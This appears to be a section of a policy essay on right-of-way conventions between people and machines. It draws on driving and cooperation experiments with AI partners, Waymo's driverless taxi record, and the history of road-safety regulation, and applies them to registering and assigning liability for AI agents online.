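The agents need a visible difference to settle who goes first, and they have no left and right. The natural choice is order of arrival, which the simulated cars also came to respect most of the time. If the agents followed it, there would be no clashes, and if each agent arrived first half the time, each patient would average 1.

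A first-come rule works differently online than at a crossroads, where a driver's wealth has little to do with who arrives first. If a dentist releases appointments online at nine o'clock, the agent that checks most often gets one first, and patients can pay for more frequent checks. Every other patient then has a reason to do the same, and the dentist's website has to answer all of their agents. Someone who telephones at five past nine never gets an appointment. The rule treats everyone alike on paper but always favours the faster party, much as a right to cross a busy road favours people brave enough to use it.

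The dentist could act as the traffic signal instead. Her system could collect requests for an hour and then draw one at random, so speed would not matter and each patient would again average 1. The agents could not easily run the draw themselves, because the loser could deny that it had been fair. A patient could also enter the draw ten times by sending ten agents, so the dentist would need to know which agents acted for the same person. Identifiers of the kind proposed in the registration view would help her. Neither rule would take into account that one patient had an abscess and the other wanted a routine cleaning, which a receptionist would have asked about.

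All of this assumes that agents lose something when they clash. If the system merely turns away the second request and the sender loses nothing, insisting is never worse than holding back, so every agent insists every time and none has a reason to learn to give way. In much online traffic, an agent's principal loses next to nothing when a request is refused, while the site pays to answer it. Drivers learned to keep to one side because they would have been in the crash themselves. A dentist can give the agents' principals something to lose too, by taking a small deposit for each request and keeping it when an agent books several appointments and abandons most of them.

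## Do people and machines learn to give way to each other?

Two agents that want the same appointment deal only with each other, but on streets and most websites, machines also meet people. If right-of-way conventions grow from use, people and machines that meet repeatedly should settle into some order without a planner. People who want machines restrained, registered or insured doubt that this will happen, or that the order would be fair. Researchers have tested parts of the disagreement in games played for money, and driverless taxis now provide a daily test on public roads.

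### Driving aids and turn-taking

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people were paired up to drive small robot cars over the internet. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane track. Each driver could earn up to $1.50 a round by reaching the other end quickly, and nothing after thirty seconds. A car that left the track lost three-quarters of its speed, so giving way cost money, but if neither driver gave way, the cars crashed. Each pair played ten rounds, enough for the drivers to take turns giving way.

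In the main experiment, each of 120 pairs drove with no aid, automatic braking, automatic steering, or both. Automatic braking stopped the car once in front of an obstacle and left the rest to the driver. Automatic steering swerved the car off the track at the last moment. Half of the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds that belonged to a run of turn-taking.

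| Driving aid | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering removed the reason to take turns. Suppose a driver gains 10 from a clear run, loses 4 by swerving by hand, and loses 3 if the car swerves automatically at the last moment.

| Your choice | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
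|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 6 |
| Go straight, no aid | 10 | 0 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 10 | 7 |

Without automatic steering, a driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve, and two drivers who take turns average 8 each. With automatic steering, going straight gives a driver a better result whatever the other does, so both go straight and get 7. Taking turns would still have given them an average of 8 each.

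The real drivers earned more with automatic steering, though. Among pairs that could send messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with about 56 cents for those with no aid. Pairs with automatic steering earned more even than those who had learned to take turns, because they drove faster and hardly ever had to wait for each other. But they lost the habit of giving way. In an extra experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it, and they gave way barely more often in the second five. Five rounds is a short time to rebuild a habit, so the effect might fade over a longer period. In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that realistic surroundings made people communicate and reciprocate more, but that automatic steering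 outweighed the gain.

Two drivers with no aid and no messages took turns in only about one round in twenty, even though they were in equal positions and met ten times in a row. This counts against the idea that conventions grow from use. When drivers could send two fixed phrases, turn-taking rose almost fivefold. Conventions may depend more on having a way to signal than on time, and many websites give people no way to signal to an agent.

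### Taking advantage of a polite machine

The drivers on the track were all people, with machines helping them. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied how people treat a machine when it is the other player. Participants played a game once, for money, and were told whether they faced a person or an AI system. The AI system cooperated as often as people did in the same game, so the only difference was what participants were told.

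In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. When the first player trusted them, 75% of second players shared with a person and 34% shared with an AI system, though they had not expected the AI system to be less generous than a person.

The researchers also ran a version of chicken, which is closer to a crossing. If both players yield, each gets 70 points. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100, and if neither yields, both get nothing. When the partner was a person, 69% of players yielded, compared with 56% when it was an AI system. Players expected about 70% of either kind of partner to yield, which made going worth 70 points on average and yielding only 55. Something other than money therefore led most people to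 yield, and it was weaker when the partner was a machine. In the Trust game and others, players reported guilt about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI systems.

People took advantage of machines when they stood to gain, not out of hostility. In a further game, a player who betrayed a cooperative partner would finish ahead of that partner but earn less than by cooperating. The cooperation rate was 86% with people and 80% with AI systems, which is not a significant difference. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that driverless cars will cause jams at the roadside if nobody lets them into traffic.

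The behaviour varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*). In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players shared with an AI system and 66% with a person, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Japanese players who exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The researchers describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. "Weaker" would be safer, since players in the Trust game still shared less often with the AI system than with a person, but the difference between the two countries is well supported statistically. Norms of consideration can evidently extend to machines, so people are not bound to behave as the Americans did.

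### Machines that talk and bargain

The AI systems in those experiments could not speak, and nobody met them more than once. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player earns more in any one round by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and the rest played against each other. Each player earned 30 points a round when both cooperated and 17 when both betrayed, and a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 37.

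After every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 150 points each. If one betrayed the other, who then never cooperated again, the betrayer could expect 105 points, made up of 37 from the round of the betrayal and 17 from each of the four further rounds expected. Betrayal would earn more than cooperation if the chance of another round fell below 35%. This matters for agents online because many of them visit a site only once.

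Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added only about one more percentage point. People who could chat before every round cooperated with the model about eight points more often than with a person, although the gap faded with practice. The most common strategy with a human partner was to copy the partner's last move, while with the model it was to cooperate regardless. When cooperation with the model broke down, the person had nearly always stopped cooperating first.

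This is the best evidence so far that people and machines can reach an understanding quickly. But Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing each other without chat, so they cannot tell whether conversation removed a bias against machines or there was none in this setting. The model also cooperated on its first move in about 90% of games or more, and a company could instruct its agents not to.

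Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested AI agents with different characters. Their 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each round, so they had no ongoing relationship to protect. The partner was a person or an AI agent instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair, where fair meant weighing both sides' interests with a slight preference for its own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with the agents that always cooperated and kept every promise. Many participants seem to have seen constant cooperation as a chance to take advantage of the agent.

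Other experiments suggest remedies, each with a drawback:

- **Rewards and punishments.** In a group game with nearly 2,000 people, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, found that the two together closed the gap between partners whom players took for people and those they took for machines. Neither did so alone. On a website this would mean letting users punish agents, which few sites allow.
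- **A visible principal.** Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people divide 100 points with a person or with GPT-5.4. People offered 41.7 points on average to a person and 38.2 to the model. When the model's earnings could go to another participant, offers stayed the same, but people accepted 98% of its unequal offers instead of 86%. There were only 26 people in each group, and they had to work out for themselves that somebody else might benefit.
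- **Uncertainty.** Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT decided for their partner, but not when they were unsure who was deciding.

The last finding is a problem for registration. An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with a machine, and in some settings an agent that honestly identifies itself will fare worse. The bargaining result suggests a partial answer. The identifier could make clear that the agent acts for a person, even if it does not reveal who. That would at least correct the impression that cheating an agent harms nobody.

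Machines may also fail to reciprocate. GPT-4 failed to take turns, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a prompt designed to make the model think about its partner improved its coordination significantly. If so, whether agents take turns depends partly on how people configure them. Delegating to machines can also make those people behave worse. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites research in which people found it easier to be dishonest through a machine, which may carry out instructions that a human assistant would refuse.

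### The walker and the car that always stops

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, modeled crosswalks as a game of chicken. In his model, pedestrians regain the priority they lost in the 1920s once they can trust cars to stop.

In the earlier crossing game, going first is worth 2 to the walker and being hit is worth −100. If the driver fails to stop with probability *p*, a walker who steps out expects 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is 2 − 102*p*. He gains by stepping out only if *p* is below one in 51. If a driver fails to stop one time in ten, stepping out is worth about −8, so the walker waits. With a driverless car that fails one time in ten thousand, it is worth almost 2, so he steps out every time and the people in the car wait.

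In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined a future in which pedestrians had gridlocked Manhattan because they knew self-driving cars would stop for them. He also saw a benefit, since neighbourhoods might become places for walkers again. Traffic engineers might see only the gridlock and put up fences, as Los Angeles put up signs and then arrested jaywalkers.

The prediction assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes Millard-Ball's caution that this would be difficult while such cars were rare. But Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, uses cars with conspicuous sensors on the roof. A pedestrian can easily recognise one but still has to cross the next lane, where a person may be driving.

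Some evidence from streets supports the model. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers refused to give way to driverless cars at junctions more often than to other people. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi to pester the woman inside for her phone number. The car did not move, though a human driver might have edged forward or reversed.

But pedestrians have not taken over the streets of San Francisco. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, which it could hardly have done if people routinely held up its cars. Pedestrians probably hold back out of habit and because human drivers are also on the road. In a 2016 experiment at Stanford University, researchers disguised a driver as a car seat, and most people crossed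 in front of the apparently empty car much as usual. Fear of fines does not explain the restraint, because since 2023 California has barred police from stopping jaywalkers unless there is an immediate danger of a collision.

Waymo's cars don't always stop for pedestrians, either. In 2024, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that they repeatedly drove past him while he was waiting at a marked crosswalk. The model is probably right about the incentive, but its main prediction is about a city where most cars are driverless, and nobody has observed one yet.

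### Assertive cars and burned cars

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like human taxi drivers, changing lanes and pulling away more boldly. The company's reason was that overcautious cars held up traffic in crowded cities. This gives Millard-Ball some support, because Waymo would have had no reason to change if its cars had lost nothing by always yielding.

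A self-driving car can assert itself with pedestrians only within narrow limits. To make them wait out of fear, it would have to ignore about one pedestrian in 51, and no regulator would accept that. It can insist on going first where the law already gives it priority, or creep forward so that people move. If it is more assertive than that, it starts to break rules. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo in September 2025 after an illegal U-turn. Weeks later the federal road safety agency opened an investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled its software.

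People have also obstructed and attacked driverless cars for reasons unrelated to who goes first. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise one, with nobody on board to remove it. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several during demonstrations over immigration raids in June 2025. The motives varied, as they did with the stones of 1904 and the attacks in Arizona, and giving way better at crossings would not have prevented the burnings in Los Angeles.

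Hubbard also reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles in California without a passenger. A motorist who refuses to let an empty taxi into traffic can see that he isn't delaying a passenger. The bargaining experiment suggests this may matter, since people treated the machine's offers more kindly when a person would benefit.

### Driverless taxis and crash figures

Waymo says its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. It also says they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. For serious crashes, the company claims a 95% reduction (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Loupia (2026),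 in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports even larger gaps for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises caution about the method.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops, in *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), identifies Austin, Texas, as an exception.

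Such errors are unlikely to explain all of a two-thirds reduction, so the cars are very probably safer than human drivers where they operate. Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

Pedestrians are safer around these cars mainly because engineers built them to brake, and less because people and cars have learned to accommodate each other. In January 2026 a child ran into the road, as children did in 1920, from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her. The company said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Her injuries were minor.

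### Who answers when nobody is driving

The San Bruno police could not write a ticket for that U-turn because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead, which the manufacturer must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can suspend the permits that the cars need, as it did with Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Manufacturers must also show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Injured people still have to rely largely on ordinary lawsuits over negligence or defective products.

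Britain has put more of the answer into law. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim directly and can then claim from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving car responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as insuring it. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and has allowed for earlier pilots of driverless taxis.

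Both systems put the burden on the company and leave pedestrians' duties unchanged. This limits what we can learn from the taxis about conventions that develop through use. Waymo's cars operate among pedestrians under permits, insurance requirements and the threat of suspension, and their good driving may depend on all three.

### What each kind of evidence can show online

| Evidence | Who may yield | What it can show about AI agents |
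|---|---|---|
| Robot cars with driving aids | Either of two people | Whether agents that smooth over clashes weaken their principals' habit of giving way |
| Single games with an AI partner | The person or the machine | Whether people take advantage of an agent they will not meet again |
| Games with conversation | The person or the machine | Whether talk and repeated dealings bring cooperation |
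| Driverless taxis | Mostly the machine | How people treat a cautious machine whose owner answers for it |

In the experiments with AI partners, people could usually exploit the machine's kindness. Online, a person often can't hold out as long as an agent. Suppose a landlord's agent haggles with a tenant over a deposit. The agent can send messages at midnight for a month, while the tenant has a job. The tenant gives way, and the record would look like an agreement. None of the games measured this, because both sides had the same number of moves and the sessions lasted about an hour at most.

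The owner of a small website may never notice an agent visiting it. In effect the owner gives way, because the server keeps answering the agent's requests until the owner sets a limit. Games between two attentive players cannot show much about this situation. The experiment on driving aids comes closer, because automatic steering let people stop noticing other road users.

### Results that would change minds

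Two findings would weaken the case for making the faster party carry the burden. One would be that agents under no special limits came to yield to people through repeated contact alone. The chat experiment offers a little evidence of this, but its model was cooperative from the first round. The other would be that cautious machines harmed the people they were meant to protect, for example by delaying ambulances.

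People who trust ordinary law and markets will welcome the crash figures, but the figures are hard to interpret, since California regulates driverless cars heavily. Austin is more interesting because Texas required no state permit for driverless cars until 2026. A worse record in one city could have many other causes. But if lightly regulated cities kept doing worse after allowing for their roads and traffic, that would be a good reason to doubt that lawsuits and reputation are enough.

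Supporters of registration should worry most about disclosure. A useful experiment would have the same agent deal with real customers under the labels "person", "machine" and "machine acting for a person whom a registry can identify". If the agent did no better under the third label than under the second, honest operators would have a strong reason to hide their agents, and registration would have to be compulsory to work.

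The case for adapting streets and websites to machines depends on machines being unable to cope with people as they are. Waymo's record among pedestrians weakens that case. If pedestrians blocked driverless cars as often as Millard-Ball predicted, the case would be stronger, and respectable people would soon support fences again.

People who expect conventions to grow from use need a result that no experiment has yet produced. The experiment would have agents from several companies deal with people over months, with something of value to both at stake and no instructions for the agents to be polite. If turn-taking appeared and the slower party got close to half the turns, doubters would have to concede part of the argument. If people simply stopped asking for a turn, the result would resemble what happened at the Los Angeles kerb in 1930.

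## What the figures show about early and late regulation

Road deaths are useful for judging whether a society does better to regulate a new machine early or to wait until most people use it. Americans have counted them for over a century, during which states and countries adopted different rules at different times. Laboratory games and a few years of driverless taxis cannot answer that question.

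### Deaths per mile and deaths per head

The longest series is the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), which lists deaths and miles driven for each year. The last two columns below are its figures divided by the population.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people | Miles driven per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 4,079 | 39.8 | 4.2 | 105 |
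| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 450 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.0 | 29.4 | 2,100 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.2 | 21.8 | 3,000 |
| 1969 | 55,043 | 5.2 | 27.2 | 5,200 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 | 14.9 | 9,700 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 9,700 |

Between 1913 and 1937, American motor deaths per mile driven fell to about a third of their earlier level, but miles driven per head rose twentyfold, so a person's yearly risk of dying in a motor accident rose sevenfold. The rate per mile is useful for judging whether driving has become safer, but the rate per head better measures what cars did to everybody, including people who never drove.

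The difference matters for policy because people can cut deaths by driving less. In 1943, under wartime petrol rationing, Americans drove 38% fewer miles than in 1941 and 40% fewer people died, so the death rate per mile hardly changed. This is Shavell's point about the number of trips, on a national scale. But less driving doesn't always mean fewer deaths. In 2020 travel fell by 11% and deaths rose by 7%, probably because some drivers went much faster on empty roads.

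The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923. Earlier mileages are reconstructions, so the figures for the 1910s are uncertain. But deaths per registered vehicle, which do not depend on mileage, also fell by two-thirds between 1913 and 1929.

That fall came before most states tested drivers and about forty years before federal safety standards for cars, which seems to favour waiting. The British statistician R. J. Smeed found in 1949 that deaths per vehicle fell in a regular way as countries acquired more vehicles per head. By his formula, doubling the number of vehicles cuts deaths per vehicle by 37% but raises total deaths by 26%. The formula does not include laws. Deaths per vehicle fall because drivers gain experience and cities improve roads, but also because walkers grow careful or stay away, which does not make the street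 any better for them.

The improvement also stalled. Deaths per 100 million miles fell only from 15.8 in 1926 to 15.1 in 1935, while other cities were copying the Los Angeles ordinance and teaching people to keep out of the road. If the campaigns had made streets much safer, the rate would probably have fallen further. But cars were getting faster and Prohibition ended in December 1933, so the campaigns may have prevented deaths even though the national rate barely fell.

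*American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* (2024) describes the long stability of American road deaths as "self-regulation". The rate did stay roughly between 20 and 30 deaths per 100,000 people in nearly every peacetime year from 1927 to 1981. That fits a public that demands action only when deaths exceed the level it is used to, but it does not show which action worked. The paper attributes the later decline mostly to people flying between cities instead of driving. This is hard to believe, since the average American drove almost twice as many miles in 2000 as in 1969.

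### Did the red flag hold back British cars?

The Locomotive Acts are the usual example of regulation that came too early. They applied to light petrol cars until November 1896, by which time Benz in Germany and Panhard and Peugeot in France were already selling such cars. Frederick Simms, who held the British rights to Gottlieb Daimler's engine, used it in motor boats on the Thames, which is quite direct evidence that someone lost business because of the law.

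The Acts delayed British makers of petrol cars by five to ten years at most, since Karl Benz patented his car in 1886 and sold very few before 1890. Inventors in France and the United States, which had no such national law, also sold few steam carriages before the 1890s. This weakens the bolder claim that the Acts killed the steam carriage in the 1860s.

British makers then caught up with most of their neighbours. In 1913 they built about 34,000 motor vehicles, compared with about 45,000 in France and probably fewer than 25,000 in Germany. American makers built about 485,000, but a flag rule abandoned seventeen years earlier can hardly explain so large a gap. Britain's biggest car maker by then was Ford's Manchester factory, which used American methods under British law.

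The benefits of the Acts as a restriction on cars were probably small too. According to FHWA, cars killed 36 Americans in 1900, when the country had 8,000 cars. A strict rule in the 1890s had few car deaths to prevent, so the case for such a rule depends on whether legislators will change it when the machine becomes useful. Parliament took about ten years to do so, which is slow by engineering standards but fairly quick for legislation.

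### Britain in the 1930s

Britain's speed limit changes in the 1930s are a second test of timing. The table shows road deaths in Great Britain.

| Year | Deaths | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 7,305 | The speed limit for cars ends in December |
| 1931 | 6,691 | Compulsory insurance and the Highway Code begin |
| 1932 | 6,667 | |
| 1933 | 7,202 | |
| 1934 | 7,343 | Marked crossings with beacons begin to appear |
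| 1935 | 6,502 | Towns get a limit of 30 mph in March, and the driving test becomes compulsory in June |
| 1936 | 6,561 | |
| 1937 | 6,633 | |
| 1938 | 6,648 | |

The evidence is weak for the first half of the usual story, in which abolishing the speed limit led to record deaths and new rules then brought them down. Deaths fell by 8% in the first year without the limit, and the 1934 record was only 38 deaths above the 1930 toll. Drivers had widely ignored the old limit, so abolishing it may not have changed their speeds much. The same Act also created an offence of careless driving and capped the working hours of lorry and bus drivers. Britain was in a slump, and the number of motorcycles, which were especially dangerous, was falling steadily.

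The second half is better supported. Deaths fell by 11% in 1935, although the number of vehicles grew, and stayed near the new level until the wartime blackout of 1939. Deaths per thousand vehicles fell from about three in 1934 to about 2.2 in 1938. The driving test cannot explain much of the 1935 drop, because people who had been driving before April 1934 did not have to take it. The speed limit and the crossings, along with the publicity the transport minister Leslie Hore-Belisha gave them, are more likely causes. If so, restricting cars where people walk worked well even forty years after cars arrived. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from the speed limit, which slowed drivers, and how much came from the crossings, which also relied on walkers changing their route.

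Britain's roads look safer or more dangerous than America's depending on the measure. In 1934 roads killed about 16 people per 100,000 in Britain and 27 in the United States. Per thousand vehicles, the deaths were about 3 in Britain and 1.4 in the United States. The rankings differ because Americans had almost four times as many vehicles per head, so neither comparison alone is good evidence for or against British regulation.

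### What early driving tests achieved

American states adopted driving tests at very different times, which makes the states easier to compare. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) dates the first American test to 1908, and according to FHWA's *Driver Licensing*, 1959 was the first year in which every state required one.

Barber (1928) described an early National Safety Council study in *Shall We Go All the Way?* The council used Census Bureau death counts for 1916 to 1926 from the 32 states that had them. For seven states with laws requiring new drivers to be examined, it estimated the expected death rate from each state's record before the law and the trend in states without one. The actual rates were 4% to 31% lower than expected. Economists still use this kind of comparison because it accounts for changes that affected every state, such as better brakes.

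The states also differed in other ways. The seven were California and six industrial states in the East, and they had organised motor departments that recorded accidents and could suspend licences. The council could not separate the effect of the examination from that of the departments' other work. Barber also directed a body that car makers, insurers and the American Automobile Association helped to finance, and he was campaigning for such laws. Other campaigners were less careful, and Arizona Highways' *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers* gave the result as 31%, the top of the range.

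How the tests worked makes the lower end more believable. By Barber's account, 20% to 25% of candidates failed at first, but all except 2% or 3% eventually passed. *Licensing Operators and Chauffeurs* (Stark, 1929) explains that the model law of the time also let states excuse people who had already driven safely for a year, because testing them would cause resentment and expense. An examination that excused most existing drivers and permanently excluded so few new ones could not by itself have cut deaths by nearly a third. It may have made beginners practise more, and the licence gave the state something to take away. The study modestly supports licensing machines, and doing so early, while there are few existing users to excuse.

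### Insurance and the threat of a lawsuit

Insurance may make drivers less careful, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, looked for this effect in all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used only the change in insurance that new compulsory-insurance laws produced, a method called *instrumental variables*. A direct comparison of states with many and few uninsured drivers could have been misleading, because people may buy cover because their roads are dangerous.

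Compulsory-insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a typical level of 12.9%. Each one-point fall went with about 2% more deaths, which implies that a law raised deaths by about 5%. Yet Cohen and Dehejia's main direct estimate of the laws' effect on deaths was a small fall that could easily have been chance. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid being caught. Their insurance data also start six years later than their data on deaths, so the two estimates do not cover the same years. The moral hazard may be real, but its size is very uncertain. *On the road again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, gives some support for it, finding higher death rates where states raised the minimum cover.

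No-fault insurance affects a different incentive, the threat of a lawsuit. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, and deaths rose more in states that made it harder to sue. Their figure of 2,400 to 3,200 American lives lost a year applies that 6% to the whole country's deaths, though only about a third of states had such a system. When they looked only at the four years around each law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

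Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied all the states from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states with bad accident records were more likely to adopt no-fault. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found fatality rates 5.5% to 9.9% higher than they would have been under ordinary liability. The raw fatal accident rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states, so their result depends on their adjustments for speeding, alcohol, dangerous rural roads and emergency care. Those adjustments are sensible, but other researchers who adjusted differently got different results. Loughran (2001), in *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states that adopted it.

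A small increase seems the best guess, though zero is possible. Even a small effect supports holding the person who runs a machine liable, because it means the threat of a lawsuit prevents some deaths. But these lawsuits were over negligence, so they are not evidence of whether strict liability would prevent more. Germany's 1909 law offers little help because it applied to the whole country at once, leaving no German state for comparison.

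Drivers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to be careful even without lawsuits, but someone who sends out an AI agent does not. If liability still affects drivers, it probably matters more for principals and deployers. A scheme that paid an agent's victims without proof of fault would therefore need premiums that rose sharply after claims, as Cummins and colleagues recommend for no-fault car insurance.

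### The dispute over the 1966 safety law

The death rate per mile rose between 1961 and 1966, and Ralph Nader blamed car makers for dangerous designs in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the features that became mandatory in those years, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns.

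The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the death rate had depended on income, speed, alcohol, young drivers and other factors before the law, and used those estimates to project the rate to 1972. The actual rate was close to his projection. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks. Fewer people died inside cars than he had projected, but more died outside them.

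Suppose that out of every 100 people killed, 80 are in cars and 20 are pedestrians. A regulation then requires equipment that cuts the chance that a crash kills someone in the car by a quarter. If drivers behave as before, 60 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die. If they become reckless enough to have 25% more crashes, 75 people in cars and 25 pedestrians die, still 100 in total. The regulation would have moved five deaths from people in cars to pedestrians. Anyone who wants the faster party to carry the burden should worry about that possibility, even if extra crashes cancel only part of the equipment's benefit.

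Critics found problems with Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the use of broad death rates that mixed different kinds of road user. Motorcycling was growing quickly, and the new car standards did not protect motorcyclists, so their deaths could look like harm done by reckless motorists. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the regressions and found them too unstable for prediction. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found that the rules had saved lives, with little or no sign of extra recklessness. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some extra recklessness, but the engineering gains far outweighed it.

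Crandall and Graham's answer seems the most plausible, because it accepts that people take more risks when they are safer without assuming that this cancels the whole benefit. Modern evidence supports it. Maheshri (2026) analysed registered cars and accidents in Texas over nine years and found that driver-assistance systems cut the risk of an accident by 11% to 14%. Like Shirado's players, drivers may take turns less when a car steers for them, but still crash less often.

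The law does not explain the whole decline, though. Deaths per mile fell by about 1.5% a year in the seventeen years before 1966 and by nearly 4% a year in the following twenty, but Mashaw and Harfst point out that the federal agency's own research attributes much of the reduction to factors other than safety technology. Speed and fuel prices also mattered. In 1974, after the oil embargo and a national speed limit of 55 mph, deaths fell by 16% while travel fell by under 3%.

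The record therefore supports setting engineering standards later, because regulators first need experience of how people get hurt. It gives less support to waiting as long as Congress did. Ford offered seat belts and padded instrument panels as options in 1956, so some of the knowledge was available ten years before the Act.

### Counting what agents do

Researchers could argue about these laws because doctors and coroners recorded deaths in much the same way everywhere. Car makers could influence whom newspapers blamed for an accident, but they could not easily hide a death. AI agents seldom kill anyone, and the companies that run them hold the most complete records of the agents' mistakes.

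Several public lists are meant to fill the gap. The nonprofit AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that people submit, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 new incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Both are useful for finding examples, but they measure press coverage as well as harm, so a shop that loses its customer files to a stranger's agent will probably never appear in either. They also mix incidents involving agents with those involving deepfakes and faulty chatbots.

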